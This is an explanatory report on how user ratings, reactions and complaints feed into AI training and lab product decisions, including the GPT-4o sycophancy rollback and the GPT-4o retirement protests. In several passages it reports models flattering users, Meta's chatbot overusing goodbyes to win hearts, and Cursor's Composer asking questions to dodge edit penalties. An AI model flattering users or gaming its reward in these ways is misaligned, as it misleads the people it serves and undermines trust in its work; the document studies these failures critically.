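### Which signals train a model

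According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out. If a user who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on that entire conversation. It doesn't train on business customers' data by default.

Anthropic's rules for storing and training on feedback depend on how a user gives it. When someone rates an answer in a consumer app, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* Claude Code sometimes asks users to rate a session, which Anthropic's *Data usage* describes as a simple measure of satisfaction. Anthropic records only the rating and rules out training on it or on any transcript the user then agrees to share. A bug report sent with `/feedback`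 includes the full conversation. Anthropic keeps these reports for five years and may use them to improve its "products and services", which could include training. The August 2025 version of *Data usage* ruled out training generative models on such reports and limited storage to 30 days. Anthropic may also train on feedback and bugs that business customers explicitly report, although it doesn't train on their other data by default.

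Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains on its users' behavior much more directly. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes rewarding the model when the programmer accepts a suggestion and penalizing it when the programmer doesn't. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor also trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. According to the Tab team, most other companies train on fixed datasets or pay people to judge answers, and release a new model every few months. If many users suddenly became suspicious of a model, the change in their behavior could therefore affect Cursor's models the same day. At most other companies it would take months to affect the models, if it had any effect at all.

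Meta has trained on users' emoji reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot will react to an answer with a heart. Meta chose hearts over thumbs partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week.

Ordinary messages can be feedback too. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studies messages that suggest the previous answer fell short because the user rewords a request, points out a mistake or asks for missing details.

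Labs also use feedback to decide what to release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives a new model to a small number of users before launch and compares their thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and usage patterns with those of other users.

| Signal | Use in training | Use in product decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | OpenAI has used them as a reward; Anthropic may train on them | OpenAI compares them before a launch |
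| Choice between two answers | Standard data for reward models, often from paid raters | OpenAI compares them before a launch |
| Heart reactions | Meta trained a reward model on them | Meta uses that reward model to predict how users will like a new version |
| Retries and rewording | Liu and colleagues tested this on public chat logs | May be among the "usage patterns" OpenAI compares |
| Edits accepted or rejected | Cursor trains on them | Cursor tracks how many edits stay in the code |
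| Bug reports | Anthropic may train on some | Engineers use them to find faults, as in 2026 |
| Claude Code's session survey | Anthropic rules it out | A measure of satisfaction |
| Cancellations and return visits | No documented use at these companies | Meta used return visits to choose a training signal; OpenAI used them to look for faults in Codex |

A heavy user who cancels a subscription in anger may influence a company's plans without adding anything to its training data. One who keeps paying but gives every answer a low rating could add to the training data without influencing those plans.

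Users' beliefs can bias the feedback that labs train on by changing who gives it, how people judge an answer, or whether they try to use their feedback to teach or punish the model.

### Who gives feedback

Most answers get no rating. At Meta, users gave a heart to about one message in a thousand, mostly in conversations about personal writing, recommendations or the user's bond with the AI. Many of these hearts came at the end of a friendly chat. A reward model trained on them therefore learns much more about how users like conversations to end than about what they want from code.

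Suspicion can keep people from giving feedback. In *Don’t even “Dismiss” the “How is Claude doing this session?” prompt*, a blogger warned that dismissing Claude Code's survey counted as feedback and might hand the chat to Anthropic for training. Under Anthropic's current policy, dismissing the survey records only the dismissal. But people who believed the warning had good reason to turn the survey off, and they probably trusted Anthropic less than the people who kept answering it. Turning off telemetry also disables the survey. The remaining answers could therefore make users look more satisfied than they are.

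Zhang and colleagues found that some users don't know they can opt out of training, so the data may include conversations from people who never chose to contribute. But many power users work under business contracts, and labs exclude their conversations by default, so the people who complain most about a model's programming may have little influence on the data that trains the next one.

A rumor can also make people rate more of the bad answers they see. Suppose a model gives a million answers, of which 90% are good. Users give a thumbs-up to 1% of the good answers and a thumbs-down to 2% of the bad ones, so the lab gets 9,000 positive ratings and 2,000 negative ones. Then a post claiming the model has been nerfed goes viral, and users give a thumbs-down to 6% of the bad answers. The lab now gets 6,000 negative ratings, and their share of all ratings rises from 18% to 40%, although the model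 hasn't changed.

Those ratings are all correct, so they could still be useful for training. But a lab would be wrong to treat the share of negative ratings as a measure of quality.

### How a belief colors a rating

A belief can also change someone's opinion of a particular answer, much as descriptions of a model changed its ratings in the experiment by Morabito and colleagues. Suppose a user gives a thumbs-up to any answer that seems worth at least 6 out of 10, then hears that the lab has weakened the model and starts judging every answer one point lower. An answer that would have seemed worth 6.5 now seems worth 5.5 and gets a thumbs-down.

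If the same user compares two unlabeled answers from that model, the belief makes no difference. Answers worth 6.5 and 6 now seem worth 5.5 and 5, and the user still picks the better one. If q is the quality of an answer and b is the penalty for a supposedly nerfed model, the penalty cancels:

(q_A − b) − (q_B − b) = q_A − q_B

This works only if the user applies the same penalty to both answers. If one answer is labeled as coming from a model with a bad reputation, the user may penalize only that one. A user who thinks both answers come from a ruined model may stop reading carefully and choose at random. If a fifth of raters did this, an answer that careful raters prefer 70% of the time would win only 66% of the time. The reward model would still rank the two answers correctly, but the better one's lead would shrink from 0.85 points to 0.66.

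A general belief about a model may do little harm even when a lab trains on thumbs ratings. Training mostly depends on how answers rank against each other, and a belief that lowers every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. But the belief may spread just as the model changes. Suppose a new version writes shorter answers, and a week after its release a rumor starts that the model has been nerfed. The lab now has ratings of long answers from when users trusted the model, and ratings of short answers mostly from when they were suspicious of it. A reward model trained on both could learn that people dislike short answers, even if nobody minded the length.

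General distrust can also teach a model to do less when doing nothing is an option. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward for Tab, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing no suggestion earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the model learns to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Suppose programmers would normally accept one kind of suggestion 30% of the time, but a rumor makes them warier and they accept it only 22% of the time. Its average reward falls from 0.05 to −0.03, and the model learns to stop making it. The programmers may then complain that the model has become lazy.

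Something similar happened to Composer, though the fault was in Cursor's reward formula rather than in users' beliefs. Cursor based part of the reward on the edits Composer made, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of attempting a risky edit. Jackson and colleagues noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward. The case shows how easily training can make a model do less when not acting carries no penalty.

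### When a belief attaches to a feature

Some users take short answers as a sign that the lab is saving computation. When they compare two answers, this belief counts against only the shorter one. If 20% of raters always chose the longer of two equally good answers for this reason, and the other 80% split evenly, the longer answer would win 20% + 40% = 60% of the time.

The usual formula for turning such choices into a reward model's scores, known as the Bradley–Terry model, gives:

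r_long − r_short = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The lead comes from a theory held by a fifth of the raters, but the reward model would give the same scores if every rater had a mild preference for detail.

Training can turn this small lead into a strong tendency to write longer answers. Ideal training multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. If the original model writes the long and short answers equally often, the trained model will write the long one 60% of the time when β = 1, the same share as in the ratings, and more than 98% of the time when β = 0.1. Real training is less thorough and includes other rewards, so the effect would probably be smaller.

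Meta's experiment with hearts shows this kind of amplification in a real product. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people often gave hearts when they were ending a conversation. Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a model with different weights on predicted hearts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Replies containing "bye" |
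|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, especially when the user's message was unclear. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Goodbyes tended to appear in messages users liked, and training made them almost four times as common, even though users hadn't asked for more.

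The hearts show that a reward model can pick up a superficial feature of the answers people like, and that a chatbot trained on its scores can then overuse that feature. They aren't evidence that beliefs about nerfing have changed a model, because they had nothing to do with suspicion of Meta. But if enough raters saw short answers as a sign of throttling, a reward model could learn to score short answers lower, and the chatbot could then avoid them.

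### Feedback meant to teach or punish

People also give feedback that doesn't reflect what they think of an answer. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analyzed the behavior of 657, who each listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing about it. The player actually chose songs at random throughout.

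People who thought likes and dislikes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought listening time mattered. Participants who had heard nothing about the algorithm fell in between. The instructions about listening time didn't mention likes, yet people who read them gave fewer likes than those who had heard nothing, so people probably weren't just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Participants had apparently assumed that likes mattered until they learned otherwise.

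The researchers also told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. These people rated 3.6 more songs on average and skipped through songs faster. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of all participants described trying to steer algorithms in everyday life. Some ignored songs they enjoyed so that an app wouldn't play too many similar ones.

Music listeners have more to gain from adjusting their feedback than chatbot users do. A like can improve a listener's own recommendations within minutes, whereas a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer has at most a tiny effect on a later model that everyone uses. But in the music experiment, learning what the algorithm tracked had about the same effect on people who didn't expect personal recommendations as on those who did. Some people may therefore adjust their feedback even when they won't benefit personally. A user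 who wants an old model back could mark down good answers from its replacement, but the music experiment can't show how often this happens.

Chat logs contain clearer examples of people trying to teach a model. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that came before users' praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen requests. When they read the conversations, they found that people often praised a model for answering something it should have refused. In logs from Chatbot Arena's website, some users praised a model to encourage it to go further with a harmful task. A lab that treated all praise as a sign of quality would reward the model for complying with such requests.

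The logs are also hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues labeled the feedback in every user message after the first in 108 conversations. In the conversations from WildChat, a collection of everyday chats with GPT models, 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards contained some. But when the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini whole conversations and asked it to find the feedback, it identified only 36% of the messages they had marked, and 39% of the messages it picked out weren't feedback. A complaint such as "you could do this last week" could easily count against an answer that was as good as last week's.

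Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, taking the complaints into account, then trained a model on the new answers. This helped on short questions written by researchers but not on longer and more complex ones.

A few determined people might have disproportionate influence. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found in laboratory tests on small models that one ordinary user's votes could change what a model trained on feedback presents as fact.

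### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

The best-known case of user feedback helping to make a model worse began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered people, encouraged their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It considered the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the thumbs reward, together with other changes in the update, had weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

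OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but an example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores one point higher on the main reward, and a flattering answer scores two points higher on the thumbs reward. If the main reward has a weight of 0.7 and the thumbs reward 0.3, the honest answer has the higher total, 0.7 to 0.6. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer has the higher total, 0.8 to 0.6, so training now favors flattery even though neither reward has changed.

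Before the launch, expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI went ahead. By Sunday, April 27, it had seen enough to change the system prompt, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

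Users who rated flattering answers highly were giving their honest reactions, not acting on a theory about OpenAI, but their ratings still helped produce a model that OpenAI considered worse. It is uncertain how much the reward based on thumbs ratings contributed, because the update also included changes to memory and to how the model used recent information. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

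*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar problem in Anthropic's thumbs data, where users gave higher approval to conversations in which Claude risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. The study also found that some users sent partners or relatives messages Claude had drafted and regretted it, some of them immediately. If those users had given a thumbs-up before sending the message, Anthropic would have learned only that they liked the draft.

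No published study appears to have measured how beliefs about nerfing affect a model trained on users' feedback. Morabito and colleagues measured ratings but trained no model. Cen and colleagues changed people's beliefs about an algorithm that wasn't learning from them. Meta trained a model on real reactions without asking users what they believed about the model. To test the effect directly, researchers could recruit raters and tell a random half that a lab had cut the model's computation. Both halves would compare the same unlabeled answers. Researchers would then train one reward model on each half's choices, use each reward model to train a copy of the same chatbot, and see whether the copies differed.

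### Public mood and product tests

Users' beliefs can also mislead a lab that is deciding whether to keep a change. Suppose 80% of rated answers normally get a thumbs-up. In the week that a lab releases an update, a rumor spreads that the model has been nerfed. The rumor alone would have lowered the figure to 70%, but the update improves the model and adds three points, so the lab sees 73%. If the lab compares this with the week before, it will conclude that the update lowered the figure by seven points and may withdraw it.

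An A/B experiment avoids this mistake if the lab assigns users at random and runs both versions in the same week. Both groups hear the same rumor, so the old version gets 70% and the new one 73%, and the lab correctly sees a gain of three points.

Meta ran a test of this kind on its three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. But hearts were so rare that the 9.7% gain amounted to about 97 extra hearts per million prompts, and chance would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time. The 3% figure treats every prompt as independent, but some users probably gave several hearts, so the result is less certain than it looks.

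Randomization doesn't help if users in one group can tell that they have a different version. Some Claude Code users saw "high" effort appear as "10". If many of them had taken the change for a cut, their ratings could have fallen even if the model worked just as well, and in a randomized test the drop would have looked like an effect of the new setting.

Random assignment also doesn't remove users' beliefs about what a model's features mean. If the new version writes shorter answers, people who associate short answers with throttling will rate it lower, and their suspicion will show up in the results as a fault in the new version. Even a perfectly fair test may measure the wrong thing, such as whether users like an update. OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update seems to have correctly found that users liked it.

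### What labs do about biased feedback

The simplest defense is to give user feedback a small weight and combine it with other rewards. Meta used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, both trained on experts' judgments. When hearts had a low weight, the chatbot got more of them, its helpfulness score fell by only 4%, and the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes. But the right weight is hard to know in advance, and OpenAI learned only after releasing the update that its balance was wrong.

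Labs can also check whether a reward model favors a feature such as length. Meta made sure that its heart predictor had little preference for longer or shorter answers, and the length of the chatbot's answers changed by no more than 2% after training. A similar check could limit the effect of a belief that short answers mean throttling. But it would also reduce the influence of people who just want more detail, since their choices look the same, and labs can check only for features they have thought of.

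Bad feedback is hard to remove. Meta's heart predictor sometimes gave low scores to answers that properly refused a request, because users rarely reward refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter out the examples responsible, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on the safety reward instead. Ratings influenced by beliefs about nerfing would be even harder to filter out, because a rating doesn't show why the user gave it.

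Testing a model before release can catch some of the damage. Cursor tests each new version of Composer for serious declines before programmers get it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch checks and promised to let concerns about behavior block a launch, even when users seemed to like the model. It also planned to let volunteers try new models early. Volunteers can explain problems in more detail than a thumbs-down allows, but they're likely to be enthusiasts who already have strong opinions about what the company has been doing to its models.

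OpenAI also said that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help with flattery, which people may enjoy at first and tire of later. It may be less useful against beliefs about nerfing, since someone who thinks a lab has nerfed its model may leave even if the answers are good. Long-term behavior is also hard to turn into a reward. Han and colleagues found that signals such as whether users return are much harder to predict from individual answers. Easier substitutes can make a chatbot worse. When *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) used conversation length as a sign of success, the chatbot's messages tended to become more controversial or unfriendly.

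Privacy protections limit how well labs can correct for individual users' feedback habits. Anthropic unlinks consumers' feedback from their accounts before using it, and doesn't combine it with their other conversations. This protects people who complain, but makes it harder to adjust for someone who marks down nearly everything. Unless Anthropic keeps some other identifier, it can't easily tell whether a hundred similar complaints came from a hundred people or from one.

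## How have user complaints changed labs' decisions?

Complaints can also change a product without going through training, when someone at a lab reads them and decides to act. A lab can fix a fault, bring back an old model or raise a usage limit within days. It is often hard to prove that complaints caused a decision, because the lab might have made the same change anyway. In a few cases, though, the lab has said that users' complaints were a reason.

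### How complaints reach the people who decide

Users sometimes write directly to the person in charge. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, people protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 of their English posts from nine days that month. Of the 598 that were replies, almost half addressed Sam Altman or OpenAI's account. Altman was also answering questions on Reddit, where he announced that GPT-4o would return.

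In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar describe a more systematic process. The team first gives new features to Anthropic's staff and a few customers, and releases a feature only if enough of the staff keep using it. The team also ranks users' complaints by priority and builds a test for each in that order, so that engineers can check every later model for the same habit. For example, people dislike it when Claude tells them to go to sleep, or when it finishes two parts of a five-part job and asks whether to continue.

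Cat Wu said that these tests don't yet cover everything and asked users to "be loud" with their feedback. But if the number of complaints decides which habits are tested first, one that annoys vocal users will get a test sooner than one that makes others leave without complaining. Staff are also an imperfect substitute for customers, as Anthropic found when its employees' everyday use didn't reveal the idle-session bug.

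Cancellations are hard to interpret because other users may be joining at the same time. OpenAI's Nick Turley told Heath (2025, *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*) that use of ChatGPT had risen since GPT-5 came out, even though many people protested. If OpenAI had looked only at total use, it would have had little reason to bring GPT-4o back.

Press coverage doesn't always lead to a new decision. When Axios asked Anthropic about the complaints of April 2026, the company pointed to a March 6 post in which Boris Cherny had explained how to change the effort setting.

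### "Laziness" becomes an engineering target

In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, and some blamed the winter holidays. On January 25, 2024, OpenAI released a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'", which the company defined as failing to complete a task (*New embedding models and API updates*, 2024). OpenAI also said the model wrote code more thoroughly than the previous preview.

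OpenAI took a word that users applied to many kinds of disappointing answers and gave it a narrower meaning that engineers could test for. A tester can check whether a program contains all the functions the user asked for, but not whether the model made an effort. The narrower definition left out other complaints, such as those about answers that were complete but careless.

With the update, OpenAI accepted that its model left some tasks unfinished. This doesn't show that the model had become lazier over time, since it may have had this fault since its release. The Decoder noted that OpenAI gave no details of the fix, so the update didn't confirm or rule out the winter break theory or any other explanation. OpenAI also published no before-and-after figures for unfinished tasks.

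OpenAI gave the new version a dated name and created an alias that would always refer to the latest preview. Developers who were tired of unfinished code could switch, and those who had adapted a program to the old version could keep using it. ChatGPT users had no such choice when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o.

### The removal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, 2025 (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI removed several other models from ChatGPT at the same time, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and o3. The old models disappeared as soon as an account received GPT-5 (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). If someone reopened a GPT-4o conversation, GPT-5 continued it. Programmers could still use the old models through the API.

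Turley told Heath that OpenAI wanted to make ChatGPT simpler. The vast majority of its 700 million weekly users used only the default model, and many found it confusing to choose between models with names like GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI therefore built a router, the autoswitcher, that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model for users.

The router's breakdown on launch day probably explains some of the complaints, but others were about things a working router would not fix. One Reddit user, quoted by Willison, accepted that GPT-5 might be stronger at programming but relied on GPT-4o for creative work, roleplay and emotional nuance. Willison thought the router would also bother power users because they couldn't predict which model would answer.

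Altman later told reporters that OpenAI had assumed almost everyone would be happy with a better model. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called the reaction the largest user backlash in the company's history.

### Was the router meant to save money?

Many users suspected that OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to save money. In *There's a Compelling Theory Why GPT-5 Sucks so Much*, Landymore quotes a popular Reddit post that called GPT-5 "clearly a cost-saving exercise" and said that the router "defaults to cost optimisation". Landymore found the theory plausible because OpenAI was losing money and running many models is expensive. He also pointed to strict message limits for free users and a context window (the amount of text a model can take into account) that was no larger than before. The context window is weak evidence of cost-cutting because OpenAI left it unchanged.

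Turley denied the theory, telling Heath that "it definitely wasn't a cost thing". Figures from Altman, quoted by Willison (2025), give him some support. After the launch, the share of people using a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Reasoning models generally cost more to run, so a router built only to save money would probably not have sent so many more people to them.

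These figures don't rule out savings elsewhere. Most people's questions still went to the fast model, which may have been cheaper to run than GPT-4o, and OpenAI didn't publish its cost per answer. Cost also influenced which models came back. Altman wrote that GPT-4.5 would be available only on the expensive Pro plan because "it costs a lot of GPUs".

OpenAI may have been more interested in earning money than in saving it. In *GPT-5 Set the Stage for Ad Monetization and the SuperApp*, Doug, Patel and colleagues (2025) argued that OpenAI had designed the release for its free users, who might eventually bring in money indirectly, for example through advertising. On this view, power users were right to be disappointed because GPT-5 "wasn't for them". This is the analysts' interpretation of OpenAI's strategy, but it fits Turley's emphasis on average users better than the cost-cutting theory does.

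### The return of GPT-4o

The day after the launch, Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and promised to bring the model back for Plus subscribers. He said OpenAI would watch how much people used it before deciding how long to keep it. By August 12, all paying users could choose GPT-4o again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Free users could not get it back, according to Storyboard18's *'We hear you'* (2025).

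Altman had also said on Reddit that GPT-4.1 would return only if enough Plus subscribers wanted it. By August 12, paying users could turn it on in their settings, along with o3. Either there had quickly been enough demand, or OpenAI had decided it would be simpler to bring back older models generally.

Altman's August 8 update, quoted by Willison, included three kinds of response. OpenAI fixed a fault in the router. It also brought back GPT-4o, which some users preferred, although OpenAI considered the new model better. Finally, Altman announced that Plus subscribers would get twice as many GPT-5 messages, which did not improve the model but probably created some goodwill.

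Other decisions can be sorted in the same way, though some have more than one purpose:

| Decision | Main effect | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "laziness" update, January 2024 | Fixed a fault | Developers whose tasks the model had left unfinished |
| Repair of the GPT-5 router, August 2025 | Fixed a fault | Users whose questions had gone to the wrong model |
| Return of GPT-4o, August 2025 | Restored a preference | Paying users who liked it |
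| Doubled GPT-5 limits, August 2025 | Bought goodwill | Plus subscribers |
| Return to high effort in Claude Code, April 2026 | Restored a preference | Users who would rather wait for better work |
| Reset of Claude usage limits, April 2026 | Bought goodwill | Subscribers |
| Visible limit in Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Restored a preference for openness | Developers whose requests the limit affected |

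The evidence a lab needs depends on the kind of decision. One user can be enough to prove a fault, as Fitch was with Codex, because engineers can reproduce the problem and test the repair. To decide whether to restore a behavior that users preferred, a lab has to know how many people want it back, how strongly they feel and what everyone else would lose. A lab may give out extra usage even when a complaint is mistaken, because goodwill depends on what users believe.

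### The retirement of GPT-4o

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that most use had moved to GPT-5.2. Altman had promised "plenty of notice", and it's debatable whether 15 days met that promise.

ChatGPT has so many users that 0.1% could still be a large number of people. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App* puts the number at about 800,000, assuming 800 million total users. OpenAI's announcement didn't say what total its percentage was based on, and the number would be smaller if OpenAI counted only people who used ChatGPT on a given day.

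The 0.1% figure also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. If 5% of ChatGPT's users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. Paying users also had to select GPT-4o, since it was no longer the default. From September 2025, OpenAI's safety router sent some of their messages to other models, and some people may have given up on GPT-4o for that reason rather than because they preferred GPT-5.2.

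Still, even 2% is a small minority. OpenAI also said in its announcement that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It said it had worked on the models' personality and their help with creative ideas, and had added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. So the protest may have had a more lasting effect on the newer models than on whether GPT-4o stayed available.

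The second protest was larger than the first, but OpenAI still retired the model. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the #keep4o hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, and daily posts peaked around the retirement in February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that people were angry partly because they found the newer model cold.

The number of posts therefore can't explain why OpenAI gave in to complaints in August but not in February. In August, it had removed GPT-4o without warning during a faulty launch and had no usage figures from when people could choose between GPT-4o and GPT-5. By February, it had six months of such figures. It may also have wanted to remove GPT-4o for safety reasons. OpenAI had withdrawn one version of the model because it flattered users, and Wu notes that the company described GPT-5 as reducing unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o.

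People could still use GPT-4o through the API, but on February 17 OpenAI removed the API version that had matched the one in ChatGPT. According to Wu, the newest dated version left was from November 2024, so people who moved to the API got an older model than the one they had been defending. OpenAI gave business customers more help. Its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a transition period in which organizations can turn some older models back on.

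On March 11, OpenAI also retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT, although user feedback had helped shape it. In *Restore 5.1 in ChatGPT*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a power user argued that people would move to a new model on their own if it were good enough. But people who accept a new default, as many may have done with Claude Code's effort setting, haven't shown they prefer it. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* still lists GPT-5.1 as retired.

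### Who was protesting?

The posts Lai studied came from 381 accounts. More than half of these posted once, while the ten most active wrote 28.1% of the posts. Wu's much larger collection came from 6,270 accounts, which averaged about ten posts each. Anyone judging the protest by the number of posts would overestimate how many people took part.

But the number of accounts is also a poor measure of how many people cared. If about 800,000 people still used GPT-4o every day, the accounts in Wu's collection would be less than 1% of them. The rest may not have cared, or they may have been upset and never posted about it.

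The protesters had more than one reason for wanting GPT-4o back. Lai found signs of emotional attachment in about 27% of posts and signs of reliance on the model for work or other practical help in about 13%. One person who used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called its sudden removal a "huge blow". Others wrote about losing a friend, and one user said their chatbot, which they had named "Rui", did not exist without GPT-4o. These findings only partly support *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which suggests seeing the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgment about the model's abilities.

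The way OpenAI removed the model also mattered. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", the figure was 51.6%. Lai suggests that people resist more when they feel coerced. However, some connection was likely because demands for choice counted as language about rights.

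Wu found that many protesters wanted more than access to GPT-4o. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% called on OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42% asked it to restore or keep the model. These figures are provisional because an AI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts, and Wu has so far checked only how it sorted users' reasons, not their demands. If the figures are roughly right, bringing GPT-4o back could satisfy only some of the protesters.

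### Whose wishes should count?

Labs have a strong reason to pay attention when heavy users report a fault, because these users often encounter faults before anyone else, as with Claude Code's idle-session bug. Their spending also gives labs a commercial reason to listen.

Heavy users' complaints are a worse guide to what other people want. Turley told Heath that average users "don't hang out on Reddit or Twitter" and had consistently asked OpenAI to choose the right model for them. Turley was defending his own decision, but the rise in use of reasoning models supports him. A change that power users saw as a loss of control gave many others their first experience of a reasoning model. Altman's figures show that people used these models, but not that they liked the answers.

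How typical a group of users is also depends on the product. The Information reported in 2025 that coding made up 4.2% of ChatGPT use and 36.9% of Claude use. Programmers' complaints about Claude therefore concern one of its main uses, but programmers may have little in common with most ChatGPT users. Anthropic has more reason than OpenAI to treat complaints about coding as a sign of how its chatbot is doing.

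The return of GPT-4o served a minority of paying users with little obvious harm to anyone else, since GPT-5 remained the default. It may not have been good for all of those users. Willison cites Casey Fiesler, a professor who pointed out that OpenAI had recently admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. A more cautious model might be safer for people who relied on GPT-4o for advice about their lives, but losing GPT-4o overnight could also hurt them. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that labs should not cut off a model without warning unless it poses a catastrophic risk. Notice gives people time to adjust, and the lab can still retire a risky model.

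In December 2025, OpenAI partly undid the router as well. According to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025), ChatGPT stopped automatically switching free and Go users to a reasoning model, and OpenAI said this would give them more control. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* describes their new default, GPT-5.2 Instant, as the fastest and cheapest model in its series. These users could still choose a reasoning model themselves, but few free users had done so before the router existed. Power users had asked for more choice in August, but for most free users, that choice probably meant going back to answers without reasoning.

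## How do labs explain changes, and does it restore trust?

Labs publish a lot about changes to their models, but often where few users look or after users have already noticed. For example, an entry dated February 4, 2026, in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists several cuts to the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning in ChatGPT. On January 10, OpenAI had lowered two settings, Standard and Light, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The same update accidentally lowered Extended, a setting for people who want more thorough reasoning. OpenAI cut Standard again on February 3 and restored Extended the next day.

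A subscriber who complained in mid-January that the model was thinking less on Extended would have been right. OpenAI says that cut was unintentional, though it reduced thinking on Standard deliberately. The entry explaining this came 25 days after the first cuts, and OpenAI didn't give their size or say whether answers had become worse.

### Where labs announce changes

A model's name can show whether the model has changed, if the lab uses names strictly. Anthropic has said that it doesn't alter a released model's weights without a new version number. OpenAI uses names more loosely in ChatGPT. In early 2026 it gave GPT-5.2 Instant a new system prompt and then a more "measured" tone, and it later made GPT-5.3 Instant less likely to use phrases like "You'll never believe", without renaming either model. OpenAI announced all three changes but identified the part of the system involved only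 in the first case. Even a dated name doesn't guarantee that users get the same model. In May 2025, Google began sending requests for a Gemini 2.5 Pro preview dated March 25 to a newer version from May 6.

Changelogs cover more kinds of change, but important items are easy to miss. In October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced virtual try-ons for clothes and a new way to pay in Vietnam. An entry about a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, also mentioned that some subscribers' default settings might now include Terra at medium effort in place of GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. Anyone who missed that sentence could have ended up with a different model and effort level without knowing why. Anthropic keeps three separate lists. Its *Claude Platform release notes* cover the API and developer tools, and link to one list for the Claude apps and another for Claude Code.

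Anthropic also publishes some, but not all, of its system prompts. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that for current models the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. These pages cover the website and mobile apps, so someone who checked them in April 2026 would not have found the instruction to write less, which Anthropic had added to Claude Code.

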